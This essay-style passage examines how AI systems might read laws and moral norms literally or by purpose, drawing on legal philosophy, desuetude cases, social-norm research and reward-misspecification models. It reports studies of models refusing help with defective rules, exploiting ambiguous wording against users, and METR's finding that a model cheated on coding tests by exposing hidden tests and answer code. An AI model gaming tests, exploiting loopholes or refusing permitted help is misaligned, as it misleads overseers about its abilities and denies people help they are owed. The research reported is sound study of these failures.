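# Literal and intended readings of a society's laws and moral norms when an AI system applies them

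## The question: words, purpose, practice and public acceptance

Societies write down some of what they expect of their members in statutes, by-laws, professional codes and declarations of principle. But people ignore some of these rules, bend others by common consent, and hold each other to standards that nobody wrote down. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now train their systems to follow written norms, so it matters whether a system takes a norm to be its words, its purpose, the habits of the people who live under it, or what those people would accept.

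Suppose a town council puts up a sign at its public park, "No vehicles in the park", and installs an AI system to run the gate, with the instruction to uphold the town's rules. A woman rides up on an electric cargo bike carrying two small children. Should the system open the gate?

### Hart, Fuller and the park

H.L.A. Hart introduced the park rule in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) to answer the legal realists, who doubted that legal rules settle very much. Hart wrote that the rule plainly keeps out an ordinary car. He argued that general words must have some standard cases that nobody doubts they cover, or people could not communicate through rules at all. He called the debatable cases outside this core of settled meaning a penumbra, and his examples were bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes.

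The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with a counterexample. Some local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the truck falls in the rule's core or its penumbra without asking what the rule is for. Even an ordinary car is an easy case only because we see at once that a noisy automobile has to stay out, whether the town wanted to keep the park quiet or to protect people strolling there from injury. He also considered a rule that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. One man, waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, has fallen asleep sitting upright. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second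 man and let the first go would have betrayed the law.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, argues that the letter of a rule has content of its own, apart from its purpose, and that Fuller's own example depends on this. The memorial troubles us because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. Schauer prefers the station to the park as a test, because one can dispute whether an immobilised truck is still a vehicle, but the snoring passenger is clearly asleep. In 1983 Hart conceded that a legal system might define the core of a rule by its purpose, which would let the truck in. On Schauer's reading, Hart and Fuller then still disagreed about whether law must work this way, as Fuller thought, or merely can, as Hart thought.

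The word "vehicle" applies less clearly to the cargo bike than to the truck. The *Shorter Oxford English Dictionary*, as Schauer quotes it, defines a vehicle partly as a "means of conveyance" for people or goods, which a cargo bike certainly is. But usage data suggest a narrower meaning. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, reported the words that most often appear near "vehicle" in a large collection of news text. They were words like "motor", "traffic", "fuel" and "parking"; "bicycle" did not appear. The blogger took this as a strong hint, still to be confirmed by reading the passages, that people mostly mean cars. Judges use both dictionaries and usage data to find the ordinary meaning of a text. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, ran experiments because nobody had established whether either one reliably reflects how people understand the words. So a gate system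 that "just applies the text" still depends on a choice of source for what the words mean.

### Text and purpose in four cases

If text and purpose are separate standards, an act can breach either one alone, both, or neither. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, illustrate these combinations with a household rule against shoes, which the owner introduced to keep the floor clean. The table shows their example beside some park cases, in which the town's purpose is assumed to be keeping visitors safe.

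| | Purpose violated | Purpose not violated |
|---|---|---|
| **Text violated** | A car speeds across the lawn; a guest walks in wearing dirty boots | A truck stands on a pedestal as a memorial; a guest walks in wearing brand-new shoes |
| **Text not violated** | A rider gallops a horse through the picnickers; a guest walks in barefoot with filthy feet | A family strolls in; a guest walks in barefoot with clean feet |

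Any reasonable method of applying rules gets two of the four cells right, so only the other two, the memorial truck and the galloping horse, show which method a system uses. Experimenters have put such cases to people and, more recently, to AI models. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) found that text and purpose each affected people's judgements of whether someone had broken a rule, with text counting for more.

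The grid presupposes a single purpose that everybody knows. An experimenter can ensure this by writing the purpose into the story, but a town often doesn't state the purpose of its rules. Struchiner and colleagues think it reasonable to infer that the park ban is there for safety. Fuller also mentioned quiet, and the two purposes support different decisions about the cargo bike. It makes hardly any noise, so it wouldn't spoil a quiet park, but it is heavy, and at full speed on a path full of toddlers it is the sort of thing a safety rule should stop.

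### Practice and public acceptance

A rule's text and purpose both date from when the rule was made. Two further standards come from the people who use the park now. The practised norm is what they actually do and expect of each other, regardless of what is written on the sign at the gate. Public acceptance is what they judge tolerable or right, either when asked or in reaction to what they see.

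Suppose the town's by-laws adopt the dictionary's broad definition of a vehicle, and the council minutes record that the ban followed an accident in which a van hit a child. For years, cyclists have ridden along the main avenue at whatever speed they like while the park warden looks on, but they all keep off the side paths. In a survey, most residents are happy for parents to bring children in by cargo bike but object strongly to couriers, whom they have tolerated without complaint until now.

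The gate system now has four answers to choose from. The text of the rule bars every cargo bike. Its purpose allows any cargo bike that moves slowly enough to hurt nobody. The practised norm allows all of them on the avenue at any speed and none on the side paths. The public would accept the woman with the children but not the courier behind her on an identical bike. The couriers show that practice and acceptance can differ, because people may tolerate for years what they would reject if anyone asked them. This makes the system's task harder, since a camera can record what people do but only their judgements reveal what they accept.

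### How an AI system comes by its norms

AI alignment is the field that works on getting AI systems to act as they should. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a normative problem, specifying how a system should act, and a technical problem, making the system comply. A specification is any stated target that people give an AI system, such as a reward function (a formula that scores the system's behaviour), an instruction, a statute or a written list of principles. The park by-law and the council's instruction to uphold it are both specifications.

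Many of these systems are language models, programs that produce text piece by piece and can operate other software by writing text. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. From this it learns, among other things, how people talk about rules and about breaking them. Further training then pushes the model towards the conduct the developer wants. Human raters or other AI models assess its answers, typically against specifications the developer has written, and the training makes well-rated kinds of answer more likely. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model spec. Some systems also consult their specifications while working out an answer.

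The gate system is therefore subject to at least two layers of written norms, the town's and the developer's, and a literal reading of either can conflict with its purpose. If the system turns the cargo bike away, it may have read "vehicle" too literally, or it may have read the by-law sensibly but applied a developer's principle about respecting the law too literally. A bystander could not tell which error had occurred, though each would need a different fix.

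### Obeying a norm, judging by it, holding it as a value

So far the AI system has judged whether other people may enter the park, but it could also be the one seeking to enter. Kolt and colleagues describe systems that keep to the legal rules that would bind a human in their place. Such a system makes no fraudulent claims when it markets a product and respects copyright when it builds a website. A delivery robot designed this way would meet the park sign as an ordinary road user does. Schauer points out that most of law's work happens in such encounters and never reaches a judge, as when the driver of a pickup truck, with family and picnic on board, sees the sign and turns round. An AI system that obeys the sign too literally will usually just take a detour, which is annoying but seldom worse, unless it is carrying a defibrillator to someone on the far side of the park. The harm is greater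 if a robot has legs instead of wheels, treats the sign as not applying to it, and runs through the picnic.

When an AI system judges or enforces rules, other people bear the consequences of how it reads them. They cannot avoid those consequences by being sensible, and the same reading applies at every gate where the town installs the system. Nunes and colleagues note that chatbots are already spreading in courts, and cite a judge who has urged his colleagues to consider whether language models might inform their reading of legal texts. It is hard to predict which reading a court or a town would get. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers had a panel of five models judge whether responses complied with written rules, and looked at cases where a narrow and a broad reading gave opposite verdicts. By default, most of the models tended to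 favour the broad reading, but this varied with the rule. The broad reading won outright on a rule to "minimize existential risks for humanity", while most models read narrowly a rule to be ethical and moral and avoid toxicity, racism and other harms. Schauer suggests that the best legal system might be one whose judges do not always seek the best outcome in the case before them, and it is at least an open question whether the same holds for an AI system acting as a judge.

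The remaining possibility is that training makes the norm one of the system's own aims. A literal reading would then do damage beyond individual cases like the cargo bike, because the system would value vehicle-free parks for their own sake. Someone who merely obeys the park rule stops obeying it when the council repeals it, and an appeal court can correct a judge. This system would have no reason to welcome the repeal and might count it as a loss. It would also have no reason to care about the injured child who prompted the ban.

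Real systems sometimes combine these positions. A chatbot that declines to plan the woman's route through the park keeps its own conduct lawful and also holds her to the by-law.

### Two ways for literalness to fail

Rules have this problem because they never match their purposes perfectly. Struchiner and colleagues point out that a legal rule typically picks out a type of action, such as driving after drinking, because actions of that type tend to threaten something the authority cares about. But some drivers who have had a drink pose no special danger, and some sober drivers are dangerous. An AI system that keeps to the letter will therefore refuse or punish things that nobody minds, and will permit harmful things that the wording doesn't cover. Redrafting can reduce one of these errors but often increases the other. If the town extends its ban to "anything with wheels" to catch skateboards,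 it also bans prams.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested refusal on a large scale in *Blind Refusal*, using 1,290 short requests from imaginary users who wanted help getting round a rule. Apart from a control group of sound rules, each rule was defective because the body behind it lacked authority, its content was unjust or absurd, officials applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. Across 18 configurations of models from seven families, the models refused 75.4% of the requests that concerned defective rules. In 57.5% of cases the answers engaged with the reason that undermined the rule, so ignorance does not explain the refusals. A language model wrote the requests and another graded the answers, so the refusal rate is a poor guide to what real users experience. The researchers also screened out cases in which a reasonable person could have defended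 the rule. That makes the refusals more striking, but it leaves open how models treat a defensible rule that is merely too broad, like the park ban.

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) describes the opposite failure. The researchers told a model to keep as many of its gold rings as it could, but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. One ring satisfies the barest reading of "some". Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave away a single item in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000 to spare. When asked separately what the user wanted, it answered every time that they wanted more than one. In a second experiment, the model acted as a tax agent and had to apply a clause of the form "A and B or C", with no comma to show which words belong together. The researchers swapped the tax rates to see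 whether the model would regroup the words to suit its client. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited such ambiguities most readily.

These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and their behaviour varied, with several handing over a generous number of rings. The researchers had given each model a goal that conflicted with the user's, so the results do not show that a model will look for loopholes unprompted. They do rule out one explanation of literal behaviour, that the system failed to understand what the person meant.

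## How written law and practised norms come apart

The usual name for the gap between written rules and real conduct comes from *Law in Books and Law in Action*, a 1910 article by the American legal scholar Roscoe Pound. The article opens with a scene from Mark Twain in which Tom Sawyer and Huck Finn want to free Jim by digging under the cabin that holds him. Huck would use some old picks they have found, but Tom has read that prisoners always dig with case-knives, so the boys use those until their hands blister. Then Tom asks Huck for a case-knife, throws down the one Huck gives him, and asks again until Huck understands and passes him a pick. Pound thought lawyers had long handled unsuitable rules in this way, by claiming to follow them while doing something more sensible.

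Pound traced the divergence to legal thinking that had lost touch with the society around it, to statutes that were too rigid and individualistic, and to legal machinery that was slow, complicated and expensive. His phrase covers two gaps. Judges may depart from the words of a statute, which anyone can discover by reading their judgments. People may also depart from what both statutes and judgments require, and because no legal text records this, someone has to observe what people do.

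### Ranchers and their neighbours

*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) examines whether changing the law on straying cattle changed how people behaved in Shasta County, a rural part of northern California. Robert Ellickson, a law professor, interviewed residents, mostly in 1982, about what they did when a neighbour's cattle strayed on to their land. Most of the county is open range, where a cattle owner owes nothing if his animals wander by accident on to unfenced land and do damage. But since 1945 the county's elected board has had the power to "close" the range in particular areas, which makes the owner liable there however careful he has been. The board had used this power dozens of times, so Ellickson could study the effect of changing the rule.

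Ellickson was testing a famous example from the economist Ronald Coase, who had argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a rancher and a farmer would end up with the same herds and fences no matter which of them the law made pay. Ellickson found that the rule indeed made no difference to such things as the quality of fences, but for the opposite reason. Learning and enforcing the law cost the neighbours more than a minor trespass was worth, so they ignored it and applied their own norms instead of bargaining around it.

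Under those norms, a rancher is responsible for his animals whether the range is open or closed. Residents also expect his neighbours to put up with small incursions, on a principle they call "live and let live", while both sides keep a rough mental account of who owes whom. If someone runs up too large a debt, the neighbours usually deal with him themselves. The norms are therefore stricter than the written law in open range, where ranchers must answer for damage they aren't legally liable for, and more lenient in closed range, where farmers are expected to absorb losses they could legally recover.

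The same residents fought hard over the written rule. When some of them tried to close the range around Oak Run, the two sides gathered rival petitions and met at a public hearing. People can evidently care a good deal about a law they don't use.

In *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, the historian Peter Karsten objects that Coase and Ellickson both explain such behaviour with a flawed model, in which people calculate their own advantage. His objection concerns why the neighbours ignored the law, and he does not dispute that they did. A more serious limit is that Ellickson studied people who would live beside each other for years. Strangers in a city do not keep track of what they owe each other in this way, and Ellickson did not claim that they could do without the law.

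### Laws that outlive their support

The Shasta County rules were up to date, and the board kept revising them. Many other rules go unused because opinion has changed, but nobody has repealed them. A South Carolina statute still forbids minors to play pinball, though no one arrests them for it. Karsteter (2025), writing for the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*, calls such provisions "zombie laws" and attributes their survival to the political drawbacks of repeal. Repealing an unused law takes up legislative time, wins few votes, and can look tone-deaf while more pressing business waits. Legislators who repeal an old morals law also risk seeming to favour the vice it bans.

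When judges declare a statute unconstitutional, they stop officials from enforcing it, but the text stays in the code until the legislature repeals it. If a later court overturns the ruling, the statute can come back into force without a new vote by the legislature. For example, in 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court in *Dobbs* overruled *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had protected abortion, removing the barrier to enforcing state bans older than *Roe*. Providers in Wisconsin stopped performing abortions because of a nineteenth-century statute whose status was in dispute. In July 2025, the state's supreme court ruled that the statute does not ban abortion.

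### Laws kept as statements

Legislators may also want a law on the books without wanting it enforced. The conservative jurist Robert Bork described such laws as affirmations of moral principle, arguably an improper use of the criminal law. Neely (1992), a judge of West Virginia's highest court, quoted Bork's remark in *Legal Ethics v. Printz* alongside the history of Connecticut's 1879 ban on contraceptives. When the U.S. Supreme Court examined the ban in 1961, it could find only one prosecution in more than 75 years. That was a test case against two doctors and a nurse, and the state moved to drop the charges once its courts had upheld the law. Meanwhile, drug stores sold contraceptives openly.

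It is hard to tell from this whether the legislators of 1879 hoped for prosecutions. Later legislators evidently wanted none, but they left the ban in place. By then people were buying contraceptives at the corner shop, and the ban seems to have served as a statement to them of how married couples ought to live.

### Officials who hold back

Even when legislators want a law enforced, officials may choose not to enforce it fully. They often decide case by case, as when a police officer ignores a driver who is slightly over the speed limit, but a whole government can also adopt a policy of limited enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *The Take Care Clause and Executive Discretion in the Enforcement of Law* (2014) describes accusations that the Reagan administration deliberately failed to enforce antitrust statutes and that the Clinton and Bush administrations neglected gun safety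 laws. The accusations came from opponents who had their own reasons to make them. Courts rarely settle such disputes, because they presume that they should not review a decision not to enforce. The Congressional Research Service explains that there is an exception for a policy so extreme that the agency has in effect abandoned its duty under the statute.

Discretion lets officials spare people whom a rule catches by accident, but it also lets them single people out unfairly. Karsteter notes that some states still prohibit blasphemy or unmarried cohabitation, so until a court intervened, a prosecutor could use those laws to charge someone for something all their neighbours do.

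### Whether disuse can kill a law

One remedy is for the court to hold that the law has lost its force through long disuse, a doctrine called desuetude. The classic argument for it, in the *Digest* of the Roman emperor Justinian, is that statutes bind only because the people have accepted them. Since people can show their will by their conduct as well as by voting, their silent agreement can also repeal a law. Suber, in *Amendment by Desuetude*, reports that the doctrine is common in the civil-law countries of continental Europe and that Scotland recognises it, but that England and the United States generally do not.

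West Virginia is an exception. *Legal Ethics v. Printz* concerned a lawyer whose father had lost almost $400,000 to an embezzling manager. The lawyer sent the manager a letter offering him a choice between repayment and prosecution. A statute of 1923, with ancestors going back to Elizabeth I, made it a crime to agree not to prosecute in return for money. Neely held that the statute no longer applied to victims who only wanted their money back, and gave three conditions for a criminal law to lapse:

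1. The law prohibits only acts that are wrong because they are illegal (*malum prohibitum*), and none that are wrong in themselves (*malum in se*).
2. People have violated it openly and pervasively for a long period.
3. Officials have followed a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

To illustrate the first condition, Neely remarked that a law against axe murder would still be valid even if nobody had faced prosecution under it since Lizzie Borden. He justified the doctrine on grounds of fairness, because a law that has produced no real prosecution in 20 years is unfair to the one person whom a prosecutor then singles out.

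The West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals later applied the test in a pawnbroker's favour in *State Ex Rel. Canterbury v. Blake* (2003). Prosecutors in Fayette County had charged him under a 1981 law that requires dealers in precious metals and gems to record their purchases and report them to the police. The sheriff testified that he believed nobody had ever enforced the law in the county, and the prosecution accepted that no business there was making the reports. The judges stopped the trial. All this evidence came from Fayette County, and the judges wrote that the law had lapsed there, which leaves open whether it still applies to pawnbrokers in other counties.

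Most American courts reject desuetude, the doctrine that long disuse can make a law unenforceable. Chivers (1992), in *Desuetude, Due Process, and the Scarlet Letter Revisited*, explains that courts normally set legislation aside only when it violates the constitution, and they have not regarded disuse as a constitutional matter. He also gives the constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel's reply that the doctrine does serve constitutional values, because it gives people fair warning and prevents arbitrary enforcement.

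In *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court took the majority view that laws do not lapse through disuse, because repeal is as much the legislature's job as enactment. Acts of 1872 and 1873 made it a crime for restaurants in Washington, D.C., to refuse service because of race, but for 75 years the city ignored them when licensing restaurants. When prosecutors finally charged a restaurant company with turning away Black customers, one view in the appeal court was that disuse had made the acts unenforceable. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the 1873 act, at least, was still in force, which preserved a legal protection against racial discrimination.

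Under West Virginia's test the restaurant might have won, because restaurants had openly broken the law and no one had enforced it for decades. The outcome would have depended on whether the judges thought refusing someone a meal because of race was wrong in itself or wrong only because a statute prohibited it. The Supreme Court's own opinion described the statutes as regulation of a licensed business, which could have supported the second view. Desuetude gives people a way to abolish a law by breaking it. That is harmless when the law concerns pinball, but in this case it would have let segregated restaurants repeal the rule against segregation.

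Where courts won't act, an old law can stay in force for decades before the legislature repeals it. New York made adultery a crime in 1907, with a penalty of up to three months in jail. Within weeks, according to the Associated Press (2024), the authorities used the law to arrest a married man and a 25-year-old woman, but later they seldom applied it. Assemblyman Charles Lavine, who wrote the repeal bill, said 13 people had been charged, according to the radio station WFDD. The state repealed the law on 22 November 2024. Gothamist's *Cheating on your spouse is no longer a crime in New York* (2024) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the bill, as saying that such matters are for the individuals involved and not for the criminal justice system.

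### Common conduct and accepted conduct

Repealing the adultery law brought New York's statute book into line with what prosecutors did, but the moral norm against adultery is a separate matter. Hochul did not say that adultery was all right, and many people, including some who have been unfaithful themselves, think an unfaithful husband has behaved badly even though they would never send him to jail.

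Moral principles often survive widespread disobedience. Most people tell lies, but they resent being lied to, and when caught they usually offer an excuse, which they would hardly bother to do if they thought lying was fine. A researcher who only counted lies would describe the practice accurately but misidentify the norm. Other declared values are aspirations from the start. Few people love their neighbours as themselves, and those who fall short seldom conclude that the principle no longer applies. Neely's first condition makes a similar allowance in law, since a wrong act does not become innocent by being common.

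Besides doing things they condemn, people may accept things that hardly anyone does. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a national survey of about 1,500 young married men in Saudi Arabia in early 2018. Only 4% had a wife who worked outside the home, but 82% agreed that women should be allowed to do so. To check whether the men were just giving the polite answer, the researchers asked half of them to say only how many statements on a list they agreed with, not which ones. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the statement about women gave an estimate of 80% agreement.

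Bursztyn and colleagues propose that the cause is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but believe that most others support it. Each man keeps quiet for fear of disapproval, which helps to convince the rest that the norm is widely supported. Saudi men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives judged others' views fairly accurately, while those who rarely discussed it were far off. The researchers mention a similar finding that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites favoured segregation.

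The main experiment tested whether correcting the belief would change behaviour. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them to a hotel in groups of about 30. Each group came from the same part of the city, so a typical participant knew around half the others in the room. Answering anonymously on their phones, 87% of the men said women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, they guessed that 63% of the others in the room would say the same, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess.

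The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group. Every participant could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women to jobs. The results, including those from phone calls three to five months later, were as follows.

| Outcome | Men not told | Men told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Registered wife with the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
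| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The difference in actual employment is small enough to be due to chance. The later figures also rely on the husbands' own reports, and the researchers could use answers from only 381 of the 500. All the men had some college education, though the national survey suggests that their opinions were not unusual. In a further experiment, a survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between conducting interviews by phone from home and conducting them in shopping malls for higher pay. About 33% of the women who were told about the 82% figure chose the malls, compared with 18% of those who were not. Collis cautions in a research brief on the study that such information may not have the same effect in other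 countries.

Until 2011, Saudi law required a woman to have her guardian's permission to take a job, and many employers were still asking for it when Bursztyn and colleagues wrote. The practice had outlasted the law, the reverse of what happened with adultery in New York.

### Working from the text alone

An AI system that has only the text of the law would treat obsolete statutes the same as active ones. It would warn teenagers in South Carolina not to play pinball because of an obsolete statute, and it might draft charges under that statute if it worked for a prosecutor. Deleting every dormant law from its files would leave users unaware of laws that can take effect again. A Wisconsin doctor who relied on such a system in 2022 would not have learned of the old statute that had stopped abortions there. Users need to know that a law exists, whether officials enforce it, and what could revive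 it, but the legal code shows only that it exists.

When legislators keep a law only as a statement, the danger is that an AI system will enforce it. A system running the tills in Connecticut's drug stores in 1950 would have refused contraceptive sales that pharmacists routinely made, enforcing a ban that the state had left unenforced for 70 years. A similar problem arises when a law relies on officials' discretion. Legislators may draft a rule broadly because they expect a sensible person to apply it, so a system that acts on every breach makes the rule harsher even though its wording stays the same.

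In Shasta County, the system could get the law right and still give poor advice. It would tell a farmer in closed range that he can claim compensation for grass trampled by a neighbour's cattle. He might win, then find that nobody will help him when his own animals stray. Declared moral values cause a different problem, because nearly everyone falls short of them if the system reads them as minimum standards.

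Letting the system adjust its reading of the text to match what people do can correct some errors but introduce others. It would help in the pinball example. In Washington before 1953, it would have taught the system that restaurants may turn Black customers away. In Riyadh, it would have taught the system that Saudi men oppose women working outside the home, and asking the men about their neighbours would have made the opposition look much larger than it was. The researchers got a better answer by asking each man in private for his own view.

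## Executing a stated value and serving it: the formal accounts

The researchers in Riyadh learned more by asking people than by watching them, but an AI system often has only a specification to go on. It can execute the stated value, which means following the specification as the complete and final statement of what people want. Or it can serve the value, which means treating the specification as evidence of what its authors or the public want and acting to achieve that. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of both approaches, which make the assumptions behind each easier to see.

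### Why written instructions have gaps

Economists encountered this problem in contracts. An ideal contract, which they call a complete contingent contract, would state what an agent earns for every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why hardly anyone can write one. Even a deal to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas are rotten. The parties fail to foresee some events, and for others a clause would cost more to draft than it is worth. Some facts matter to the parties, but a court could not verify them. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more or trust a judge to fill it.

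Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. Suppose a robot is trained to move boxes across an empty room, then used in a room with a vase in the way. Its reward covers only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because she knows that she would feel ashamed of breaking it and that her employer might charge her for the damage or she could lose future work. Law and custom have in effect added terms to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and conclude that robots need some equivalent of these implied terms.

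Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think anyone could simply write the terms into the robot, because whether breaking the vase is acceptable depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But if the vase is sacred, the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. The mover can handle such cases because she can predict which actions the people around her will condemn, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build that ability into AI systems. They treat this as a different project from learning individual preferences. A Shasta County rancher may not want to pay for trampled grass, but the norm that he should pay still exists.

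A robot with this ability would also pick up a community's mistakes. Men in Riyadh, for example, overestimated their neighbours' opposition to women working.

Gaps can do harm even when the designer knows about them. Teachers who are paid according to test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economic work showing that a fixed salary can be better, because a strong incentive for the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest. Similarly, a garage that pays mechanics for each repair encourages them to report faults that don't exist.

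### How an omission becomes a loss

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much harm can result from leaving things a person values out of an AI's objective. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any one makes her better off. She gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so eventually the robot can increase one only by reducing another. It keeps going until it can't score any higher on its objective.

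Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. A cap of 100 on the sum of their squares represents limited attention and screen space. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designer puts only ad revenue and engagement into the objective.

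Suppose ad revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18, and that nothing can fall below zero. The system can at first raise the total to 20, the best possible, by bringing all four attributes to 5. But its score counts only ad revenue and engagement, so it continues until those two each reach about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Its score has then risen from 6 to 14.1, while the total value to the designer has dropped from 18 to 14.1.

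Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes.

How much this hurts depends on how low the minimum is. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Pick any level of utility, however low. The robot will eventually push the person below it, whichever attributes her objective includes, as long as two things are true:

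- Some omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level must be compact.)

Diminishing returns are a typical reason the second condition holds, since each extra unit of ad revenue adds less value and requires giving up more of everything else.

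The theorem is about a system that pushes an objective as far as it can, and most legal rules don't require that. A gate system that turns vehicles away and otherwise leaves the park alone is treating the by-law as a limit on what may happen. It would be closer to the system in the theorem if the council told it to minimize the number of vehicles, which it could do by locking the gate to everybody.

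A designer can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the objective gives a large reward for reaching the real goal and a small one for reaching an intermediate stage. After reaching the goal, the system has to spend a long time in a state that gives little reward, so it gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate stage forever. A park without vehicles is such an intermediate stage if the council wants children to be safe.

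Redrafting an AI system's goal closes only the gaps that somebody has noticed. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) imagines an AI adviser that manages a woman's retirement savings. Its first goal is to maximise her expected wealth, so it makes extremely risky investments. Its designers change the goal to maximising the probability of a comfortable minimum. The next version makes her rich on paper, but with assets that she can't sell without making their price collapse. Nay adds that a more capable adviser might bet against certain shares and then cause a plane crash to bring them down. Nay's example illustrates why he regards every reward as a proxy for what people want.

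### A model that passes the test without doing the task

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported evidence of a real model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, behaving this way. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

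GPT-5.6 Sol often got its results without solving the problem. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to check the answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software set-up, and METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

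| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The estimate of the model's capability varies more than twentyfold depending on whether passing the test counts as doing the task.

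Not all of this is literalism. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment, which satisfies the scoring while defeating its purpose. But it also includes using strategies the task forbids, which violates the task's wording as well as its intent. METR believes the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, so the rate may differ in ordinary use. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

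### Reading the objective as evidence

If designers can't write complete objectives, a system might do better to consider why they wrote the ones they did. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method based on this idea. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function and tests it on maps that contain dirt, grass and targets. She doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava, so the value her function gives to lava is an accident, and a robot that executes the function may drive straight into the lava.

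Inverse reward design has the robot work backwards from what Alice wrote to what she wanted. The main assumption is that she probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour, by her own true standards, in the situations she had in mind. For any candidate version of her true standards, the robot can then calculate how likely she was to write this particular reward. This is the likelihood:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\,\big]\Big)$$

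The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\tilde w$ is the set of weights in the reward that Alice wrote, such as +1 for reaching the target and −0.2 for grass.
- $w^*$ is the set of weights that would express what she truly wants.
- $\tilde M$ is the world she had in mind, which has no lava in it.
- $\xi$ is a path that the robot might take, and $\phi(\xi)$ is a list of the path's features, such as how much grass it crosses.
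- $w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)$ multiplies each feature by its true weight and adds up the results, which gives the true value of the path.
- $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)$ is the probability that a robot with the written reward would take path $\xi$ in the world Alice imagined.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those paths.
- $\beta$ is a number for how good Alice is at writing rewards. If it is zero, her choice of reward reveals nothing about her wishes.
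- $\propto$ means "is proportional to".

The robot then combines the likelihood with what it believed beforehand, using Bayes' rule. The result is the posterior, its belief about Alice's true weights after reading her reward:

$$P(w = w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)\, d\tilde w$$

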